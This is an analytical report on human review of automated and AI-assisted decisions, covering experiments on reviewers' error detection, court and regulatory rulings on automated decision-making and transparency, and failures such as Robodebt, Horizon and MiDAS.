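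Participants were right 71% of the time after using the chatbot, but would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answers. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to spot its errors, but not enough to outperform it. The group that had read both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference too small to be reliable. The group that had read both arguments was more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis that was not planned in advance. That group's stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

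A caseworker could be given a note that makes the best case that the claimant is honest, alongside the reasons the system flagged the claim. She may need the note most when the flag is wrong. But a model that could write a persuasive note for any claimant would also help fraudsters, so the agency would have to measure how often the notes help caseworkers catch wrong flags and how often they lead caseworkers to clear fraudulent claims.

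Looking up more information does not always help people catch errors. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a chatbot's answers online, and participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. The researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve. The chatbots in these studies are several generations old, so the 75% figure can't be applied to current models, but people's tendency to look for confirmation is unlikely to have changed as quickly.

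### What the remedies achieve

Evidence is limited for the popular remedy of making caseworkers reach their own view before they see the model's output. All of Recchia and colleagues' participants recorded their own answer first, yet after they consulted the chatbot, the average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped. Withholding the recommendation altogether, as DWP does with its risk rating, is better supported. In Benk and Miller's experiment, this kept people's standards stable, but they took about 49 seconds per puzzle instead of 29 and were no more accurate.

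| Change | Measured result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people explore evidence without a recommendation | Standard of evidence stayed close to that of people working alone; no gain in accuracy; slower | Benk and Miller |
| Showing arguments for both answers | No reliable overall gain; more accurate when the model was wrong | Recchia and colleagues |
| Requiring a corrected value with each rejection | Fewer errors caught and fewer correct figures rejected | Beck and colleagues |
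| Offering a bonus | No significant effect | Beck and colleagues; Recchia and colleagues |
| Starting with three wrong outputs instead of three right ones | No clear effect on later items | Beck and colleagues |

The choice of reviewer made more difference than money did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants about AI a week before the task. Those with a low opinion of it caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. An agency would struggle to select sceptical staff without also selecting people who overturn correct flags, but it could at least avoid appointing only people who are enthusiastic about the model.

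Planted errors are more useful for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert. The last row of the table suggests that mistakes alone do not make people more careful, at least when nobody tells them that they missed one. But reviewers can be scored on planted errors because the correct answers are known. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes a group of AI models that assess teaching videos, asked experts to check ratings that included deliberate mistakes. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.13. They caught more of the mistakes where the AI had reported something that was not there (51%) than of those where it had missed something (40%).

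The experts could also revise their own ratings, and they revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct rating. The researchers infer that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. That could be a good sign, because an expert whose rating was already right should not change it. In the benefits agency, however, recognising a wrong flag helps the claimant only if the caseworker then overturns it.

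The agency could add 100 invented files of honest claimants to its flagged claims. If Maya overturned the flags on 30 of them, her true rate for such files would probably lie between 21% and 39%. The agency would need a similar number of invented fraudulent files to estimate how often she lets a guilty claimant through. Nobody would lose money over these files, but they would have to look real, and reviewing them would take her time.

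Reviewers' support for feedback is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Its summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. Benk and Miller's participants became better at telling themes apart after ten practice rounds with feedback, but every group received the feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement. Two of the groups given recommendations also lowered their standard of evidence between practice and test.

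Inaccurate feedback could do harm. If the agency told Maya that every claimant who failed to reply had committed fraud, she would learn to distrust people whose letters went to the wrong address. Feedback should come from cases that someone has reinvestigated.

Reviewing a sample of decisions a second time is mainly useful for estimating how many were wrong, but the estimate can be far too low if the second review is no better than the first. Suppose Maya decides claims with the help of a system that flags some of them. She has refused 480 claims, and 44% of those refusals are wrong. A colleague rechecks 50 of them, including about 22 wrong ones. If he is no more skilled than Maya and works in the same way, he will overturn about seven of the wrong refusals and three of the 28 correct ones. The agency would conclude that about 20% of refusals were mistaken. He would probably overturn even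 fewer if he could see the flag and Maya's decision, since both would influence him. The second reviewer has to investigate the claims more thoroughly than Maya did, without knowing the outcome and with enough time to contact the claimant.

Hurriedly rechecking every output would be a poor way to catch a system's errors. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

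### From the laboratory to the office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most discussion of oversight for being either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial tasks. The studies described here mostly fit that description. A caseworker differs from their participants in ways that could make her better or worse at catching errors. She has more information and training, and her mistakes have real consequences, but she also has a queue of cases and a manager, and sees the same kind of flag every day for years.

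Reviewers who use a tool repeatedly may come to trust it too much, stop paying attention to its alerts, or learn when to believe it. Few researchers have measured these effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour might change with repeated use.

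Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of using a tool for the first time from the effect of getting used to it:

long-run effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that seeing the system's flag raises a caseworker's share of correct decisions by six percentage points in her first week. After a year, she does nine points worse with the flag than she would if she were seeing it for the first time. The long-run effect is a loss of three points, although a one-week trial would have measured a gain of six. The "skilling effect" is the difference in performance between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it. An agency should know this effect before it counts on its staff to take over when the model fails.

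An agency can measure how much the model influences its staff without knowing which claimants are honest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, which concerns college admissions, proposes asking only whether different scores would lead to different decisions about the same person. If two equally accurate versions of the fraud model disagreed about a claimant, and the caseworker's decision depended on which version's score she saw, she would be passing on an arbitrary difference that she was supposed to correct.

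Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring accuracy over time by assigning reviewers at random to different schedules. Some always see the model's output, some never do, and others start or stop at different dates. The benefits agency could do this by mixing randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones and hiding the flag from some of its caseworkers. It would also need independent investigations to establish which claimants were honest. But reviewing its flags occupies only about two full-time caseworkers, too few for such an experiment. Agencies of this size would have to run one jointly, with the same model and similar working conditions.

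## What courts and regulators have accepted

Courts and regulators have had to decide when an organisation may rely on a system that it cannot or will not fully explain. Judges almost never have a long-running experiment on caseworkers to consult, and must work from one complaint, the relevant law and whatever records the organisation kept. Courts and regulators have based their rulings on whether a person took the decision, what the organisation must disclose, and what a later review must be able to do.

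### When the score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

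Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument that Article 22 does not apply to a credit agency that only produces a score. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

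The Court reasoned that a "decision" can be anything that significantly affects a person, which includes calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The Court also had a practical reason. If the score were only a preparatory step, the credit agency would know how it had calculated the score but would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but would generally lack the information, so the two companies could have used the problem of many hands as a legal defence.

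As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions to Article 22 applies. A benefits agency would probably rely on the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The CJEU held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. It left the German court to decide whether German law met the conditions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

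The hypothetical benefits agency would probably not fail the reliance test based on its figures. Its caseworkers refuse 340 of the 600 flagged claims, or 57%, which is well short of "almost all". Two of the caseworkers, Paul and Maya, each refuse 80%, but the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Under the test, Paul also appears as independent of the model as Maya, even though he overturns flags without opening the files.

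It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an agency that builds its own model. The Court was worried about the gap that arises when one organisation holds the information and another makes the decision, which does not arise when a single agency does both.

### Drivers whose accounts closed automatically

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, its largest fine on the company, for taking fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. The authority found that no person was involved, whereas in SCHUFA a person may have signed the refusal. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*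 traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). Nobody had intervened in the deactivations, and their effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot work or earn.

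Uber disputes the size of the fine and some of the facts. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority says software sometimes did remove low-rated drivers permanently. Uber also said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and the fraud suspensions that the French complaints began with. Uber said it had ended the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

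Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board noted on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision, and on 4 November the law firm Mills & Reeve still described the fine as under appeal in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

If the decision stands, its treatment of temporary suspensions may matter most to benefits agencies. It would mean that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a person review a case after software has stopped someone's income. By the Dutch authority's reasoning, each of the 1.1 million times California's unemployment agency stopped payment on a claim would have been an automated decision, whatever a caseworker concluded afterwards. The invented agency avoids this problem because its caseworkers consider flagged claims before it stops payment.

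The authority found no human involvement, so its fine does not establish how much is required. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that question in 2023, when several Uber drivers challenged their removal for alleged fraud. Uber said that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that their part was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. Uber therefore had the burden of proving that its reviewers were real decision-makers. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority took a similar position in draft guidance from March 2025, writing that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it.

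In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation that met those conditions could leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it.

### Canadian visa officers and their spreadsheet

Canadian judges have given much less weight to the software. Canada's immigration department processes many visa applications with Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that shows officers the details of applications and helps them write up their decisions. The department says that Chinook does not use artificial intelligence or make decisions.

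In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the department's Chinook software had in effect made the decision, and that the decision could not be reasonable until the department explained how the software worked. The Federal Court rejected both arguments. According to the evidence, an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the material. The judge added that a court should uphold or overturn a decision based on the decision itself and the record behind it, whether or not the officer had used artificial intelligence.

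Canadian courts require an official's reasons to be intelligible and to fit the evidence. They have overturned visa refusals in which an officer used stock phrases that had no visible connection to the applicant's documents. An applicant can win such a case without learning anything about Chinook, the software that immigration officers use to help process visa applications.

But the Canadian approach assumes that the written reasons are the officer's own. If a tool suggests standard wording for a refusal and the officer accepts it in a few seconds, the reasons may still look adequate. The court also reviews one file at a time, so if the way Chinook presents applications led officers to overlook the same kind of document repeatedly, nobody could discover this from a single refusal. SCHUFA would have had a different outcome under this approach, because a Canadian judge would have asked whether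 the bank's refusal was reasonable, whereas the CJEU asked how often banks follow the score.

### Two secret formulas in American courts

American judges have disagreed about whether people may lose their liberty or their jobs partly because of a formula that nobody will show them.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, that put him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

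The court ruled against him, noting that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the scores. It forbade judges to let a score determine a sentence and required them to name other factors that independently support the sentence. It also ordered that future reports warn judges in writing that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often.

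The research Green cites suggests that people defer to software even after training, which would make warnings a weak protection. The justices also knew little more about COMPAS than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of the tool had been a significant problem in the case. Her colleagues had turned down a request from the tool's developer to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

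A federal judge in Texas was stricter that year. When deciding which teachers to dismiss, Houston's school district used a "value-added" score, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores. It had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a wrong score, because that required rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

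The judge refused the district's request to dismiss the teachers' due process claim without a trial. He thought that teachers who could not verify their scores had no meaningful protection against losing their jobs by mistake. If a secret formula was incompatible with due process, he thought the remedy was to stop the district from using it for dismissals, not to make SAS reveal it. France's Constitutional Council adopted much the same solution a year later for decisions made by algorithm alone.

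The Houston case settled in October 2017, before trial, with the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that they could not verify. The case is therefore weaker authority than *Loomis*, which a state's highest court decided. The judge had rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational to be lawful, so the district could have kept an imprecise formula if it had let teachers check it.

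### The procedure and principles actually applied

European law gives people a right to more information, at least about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her only that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

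An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided the agency had already done enough. A second court appointed an expert to say what a proper explanation would contain. He wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

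In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Merely sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process does not meet this requirement, because neither is a clear enough explanation. The Court also held that an organisation must give this explanation even when the calculation is complex.

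The Court suggested that the Austrian judge might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which an agency can produce by rerunning a model it cannot read. However, the Court presented this as one possibility in a profiling case and did not say it would always be enough. A LIME explanation seems more doubtful, because it describes a simpler substitute for the model, and the Court asked for the principles the organisation actually applied.

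The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access to information whenever it would expose a trade secret. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. De Laat proposed a similar division of access. The outcome is uncertain for both sides, since a judge might order full disclosure in one case and very little in the next.

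CK's case also shows why an explanation needs checking, because she was told that her credit was good while the phone company was told the opposite. The CJEU said that if this was so, the agency must let her see the profile it actually used and explain why the results differed. A published commitment to each score, of the kind Kroll and colleagues proposed, would let a customer check whether the score in her letter was the one the company received.

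### Source code for anyone who asks

Spain's Supreme Court has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies as a "vulnerable consumer" and receives a discount on their electricity bills. As *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains, the Civio foundation brought a claim against the responsible ministry to obtain the program's source code, after finding that the program was turning down people who were entitled to the discount. The ministry refused to release the code, and two lower courts supported it, citing intellectual property and security.

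In September 2025 Spain's Tribunal Supremo overturned those decisions and ruled that the ministry must provide the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the court weighed the public's interest in access against the limits in Spain's transparency law. It described access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against public authorities, not just a principle to guide them. It found that neither the state's intellectual property nor its general security concerns outweighed that right in this case.

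BOSCO applies eligibility rules that are already public, so anyone who reads the code can check whether the programmers translated the rules correctly. Citron described such translation errors in American benefits systems. The ruling would help less with a learned model, whose code may reveal little without its parameters and training data. The balance of interests would also differ for a fraud model, which fraudsters might exploit if they could read it. Knowing exactly how BOSCO works would not help a household cheat any more than knowing the published rules does.

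### Where the disclosure rulings conflict

| Case | Who could not see the calculation | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The defendant and the sentencing judge | Written warnings, and other grounds that support the sentence |
| Houston teachers | The teachers and the school district | A trial on whether the secret scores violated due process |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The customer | An explanation for her, and disclosure of claimed secrets to a regulator or court |
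| BOSCO | Applicants and the public | Release of the source code |

The sharpest conflict is between *Loomis* and the Houston case, since both concerned a private company's secret and the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Wisconsin court found it sufficient that Loomis could check the facts used to produce his scores. The Texas judge thought that teachers also needed to be able to verify how their scores were calculated from the data. The cases differ in that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence, while Houston used the scores as a basis for dismissal. However, this difference reconciles the rulings only if those other reasons would have led to the same sentence without the score, which only the sentencing judge could say.

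*Loomis* also conflicts with the European approach over what the court must see. The Wisconsin justices ruled on a method they had not examined. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that relies on a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a judge, though the company may be able to withhold it from the customer.

The two European rulings are compatible because they concern disclosure to different recipients. The CJEU considers a formula inadequate for someone like CK, who needed to understand one decision well enough to contest it. The Spanish court ordered the release of an entire program to Civio, which wanted to check software that processes everybody's applications and had people who could read it. A country could require both kinds of disclosure, and an applicant who received only BOSCO's source code would still be entitled to ask for an explanation she could follow.

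### A person who can change the result

Law in the United Kingdom and California, and a ruling in South Africa, concern what a review of an automated decision must be able to achieve.

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. According to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer can influence the outcome, has the authority and competence to disagree with the software, and weighs its output along with the other relevant information. Approving outputs as a formality does not count. These rules don't prevent an organisation from using an opaque model, as long as the reviewer has something besides the output to consider.

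The Act also permits more decisions without any such reviewer. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that an organisation can now justify an automated decision by its legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. The organisation must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it that includes human review. The firm adds that Uber's system would not necessarily have been legal in the UK.

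This moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask. Suppose the benefits agency refused all 600 flagged claims automatically, and one in ten of the 300 honest claimants requested a review. Even a perfect reviewer would clear only 30 of them. Maya, who makes many mistakes but sees every file, clears 90 before they lose any money. The perfect reviewer would match her only if 30% of honest claimants asked for a review. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, so an agency could not assume that most people would ask.

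California's SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and requires a person to check the system's output independently. This goes further than a right to contest, because the check happens without the worker having to request it. The employer can still use an opaque model. If a system flags a delivery driver for theft, for example, a manager can look at the delivery records and speak to the customer without knowing what led to the flag. If there are no records and no customer to speak to, the manager has no independent evidence to check the flag against.

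### A grant system that counted every deposit

South Africa's experience shows that a review is of little use if it cannot consider new facts. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays 370 rand a month, about US$23. The legal scholar Gaffley says that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the results of automated checks as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts for income and government databases for other signs that they did not qualify.

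The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security.

The system did not use a complicated model. One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, though a deposit could be a loan or money held for somebody else. The databases contained errors and old records, so an unemployed person could appear to have a job. Appeals were also online, which put people without internet access at the same disadvantage as when they applied. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Gaffley. The government had changed the rules as well as the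 software, so the fall alone does not show how many people the system wrongly refused.

Publishing the source code, as in Spain, would have confirmed that the software counted every deposit as income, but it would not have helped an applicant prove that a deposit was a loan. She needed someone who could look at her evidence and disregard the check's result. The government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal, and Gaffley warns that a ruling in its favour could put digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards.

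The South African judgment requires more of a review than the UK Act does on its face. British law guarantees access to a human reviewer, and the regulator's guidance describes what that reviewer must be able to do. The South African court considered whether the whole arrangement, including the data, the test and the means of applying, let eligible people obtain the grant. SB 947 covers the reviewer's task but leaves her to judge the quality of the data.

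### How much opacity the law tolerates

Almost all of this case law is about secrecy. Experts could have explained how BOSCO and the South African checks worked, and nobody claimed that the makers of COMPAS, the SCHUFA score or Houston's teacher scores did not understand their own formulas. Judges have rarely had to rule on a model that remains unintelligible after full disclosure, so any conclusion about how they would treat one is partly a prediction.

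Courts most readily accept secrecy about a model when the decision rests on other grounds. If a caseworker refuses a claim because she found undeclared income, the agency could probably defend the refusal in any of these countries without disclosing how the model works, although a Spanish-style request for the code would be a separate matter. If the model's flag is the reason for the refusal, an agency in the EU needs a law that authorises automated decisions and must explain to the claimant how the model used her data. In the United States, the outcome depends on whether the court follows the Wisconsin case or the Texas one.

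Withholding information from a claimant is easier to defend than withholding it from the court or regulator reviewing the case. European courts accept that a claimant may not see everything, provided a judge or regulator has seen the information and decided what to withhold. *Loomis* is the exception, because the court allowed information to be withheld from both the claimant and itself, but only for a score that was not supposed to decide anything. Elsewhere, an agency that buys a model it may not inspect is in a poor position, because it cannot give a court information that the supplier has withheld from it.

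The CJEU, the French Constitutional Council and the Italian Council of State all require an explanation however complicated the software is, so an agency that cannot give one must either change the model or have a person decide on her own grounds. The second option is cheaper and receives less legal scrutiny. Courts have asked whether a reviewer existed, what she was qualified to do and how often organisations followed the score. No court in these cases required the organisation to show how many of the software's mistakes its reviewers had caught.

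## Who answered when decision systems failed

The court cases so far mostly concerned a single decision or rule. After a large failure, inquiries and auditors can read internal papers and question officials about the whole system, which makes their findings a harder test of the four views. Of the four failed systems described here, only the Dutch one is known to have used a model that learned from data.

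### Robodebt's annual average

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, some dating back to 2010. People on benefits had to declare their income every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services checked these declarations against their annual income in tax records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the software divided the annual figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match the declared income.

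Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly declared no income. The robodebt software would spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. This flaw led the Federal Court to declare the debt notices invalid in 2019, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

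Anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault with a calculator, but the people receiving the letters did not know it. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters did not explain the debts, so recipients could not tell whether the debts were wrong. A sentence explaining the average would have told the casual worker what to dispute. The case therefore supports the view that decisions need reasons, since even a readable rule is little help to people who never see it.

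A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's findings that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm and that the department issued debts "with no review". A caseworker could have found the casual worker's real earnings by asking for payslips, but would have approved the same unlawful debt if instructed to apply the average.

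The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age puts the number who received debt notices at 526,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

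APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records that the government persisted with the scheme for almost three years after it came under heavy public criticism in 2016. The scheme may have lasted that long partly because officials misled the people responsible for checking it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that in 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior official, led colleagues at the Department of Social Services to believe that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving out legal advice from 2014. The Ombudsman, a forum in Bovens's sense, asked for the right documents but still received a false account of the software, even though the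 software was simple.

### Dutch parents and a hidden risk score

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefits. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully factored in whether applicants had Dutch nationality. Staff manually checked the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were given no information about why a score was high.

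This arrangement resembles that of the invented benefits agency, but much of the harm occurred after the model had picked a case. The tax authority treated the benefit as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of her own contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged their childcare.

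In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Human reviewers at the tax authority and human judges on appeal therefore applied the same harsh reading of the law. An interpretable model might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but would not have changed how much parents had to repay.

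Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and a lawyer acting for parents brought the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to light. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. That year a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Some parents who asked for their own files received page after page of blacked-out text.

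### Horizon and the missing money

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in the system could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

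British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In the first volume of its final report (2025), the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

Horizon supplied account figures but did not recommend prosecutions. Auditors, investigators, prosecutors and juries could all have questioned the figures, but most began by assuming they were right. English law encouraged this by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, but subpostmasters could see neither the log nor the changes. The subpostmasters took the blame, much like the operators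 in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Horizon's engineers could understand its faults, so it was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Most people convicted on Horizon evidence did not learn of this advice for years. Outsiders established the faults only after 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court examined the technical records and found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

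### Michigan's two error rates

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. It sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, repeating Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without involving any staff. She then owed the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest.

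The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud determinations from the following two years.

| Type of determination | Number | Share that was wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

(The agency had earlier reviewed 22,427 automated determinations and found 93% of them wrong, a figure that press reports often quote.)

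The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the comparison does not establish that human involvement halved the error rate. The system decided many cases alone because the claimant had not replied, and people who never saw the questionnaire were often innocent. Staff were more likely to handle cases in which a claimant or employer had supplied evidence. If 56% of the people in those cases had committed fraud, the error rate would have been 44% even if staff had approved every accusation without reading it. The comparison could also understate how much staff reduced errors, if the system passed them the most confusing cases.

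The difference between the groups seems to matter a great deal. About 6,000 of the 40,195 automated accusations were right. If staff had reviewed them all, they would have had to stop about 29,400 of the 34,200 false ones, or 86%, to bring the error rate down to 44% without dropping any correct accusation. The reviewers in the experiments described earlier rarely did so well. Michigan's staff could look at more evidence than those participants, so the calculation does not prove that the cases differed, but review alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

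Even with human involvement, more than four in ten fraud accusations were wrong. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud determinations in 2015, the same year claimants sued it in federal court. The state's Auditor General issued critical reports in 2016.

### What opacity contributed

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Compared average income with declarations and raised debts | Scored applications for risk | Kept branch accounts | Matched claims with wages and issued fraud determinations |
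| Opaque or simple | Simple rule that letters did not explain | Learned model whose reasons reviewers could not see | Conventional software with hidden faults | Mostly simple rules that claimants could not see |
| Human review | None for many debts | Staff checked high scores; courts heard appeals | Investigators and courts, who mostly trusted the figures | None in 64% of the reviewed determinations |
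| How the fault came to light | Public criticism and court cases | A lawyer, journalists, MPs and the ombudsman | Campaigning and a lawsuit by 555 claimants | Appeals, a lawsuit and state audits |
| Scale of harm | About 433,000 people | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 | More than 900 convictions; about 10,000 people eligible for compensation | About 44,000 false determinations |
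| Main consequences | Debts cancelled; findings against officials | Cabinet resigned; state paid compensation | Convictions quashed; state paid compensation | State paid refunds and a settlement |

In each of these cases, an organisation harmed people by using a bad rule or faulty software, withholding information that would have exposed the mistake, and making the mistake hard to reverse. A model too complex to understand was not the main cause in any of them. Replacing the Dutch model with a readable one would have removed one injustice, but the other three systems already used rules or code that an expert could follow.

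These cases do not show that complex models are safe. The systems date from 1999 to 2019, when public bodies used fewer learned models than they do now. Failures involving simple software may also be easier to discover. Once lawyers knew that Robodebt averaged income, they could show with one payslip that the average was wrong. Critics of an opaque fraud model would have needed thousands of outcomes to show a similar fault, so some failures of that kind may never have reached an inquiry.

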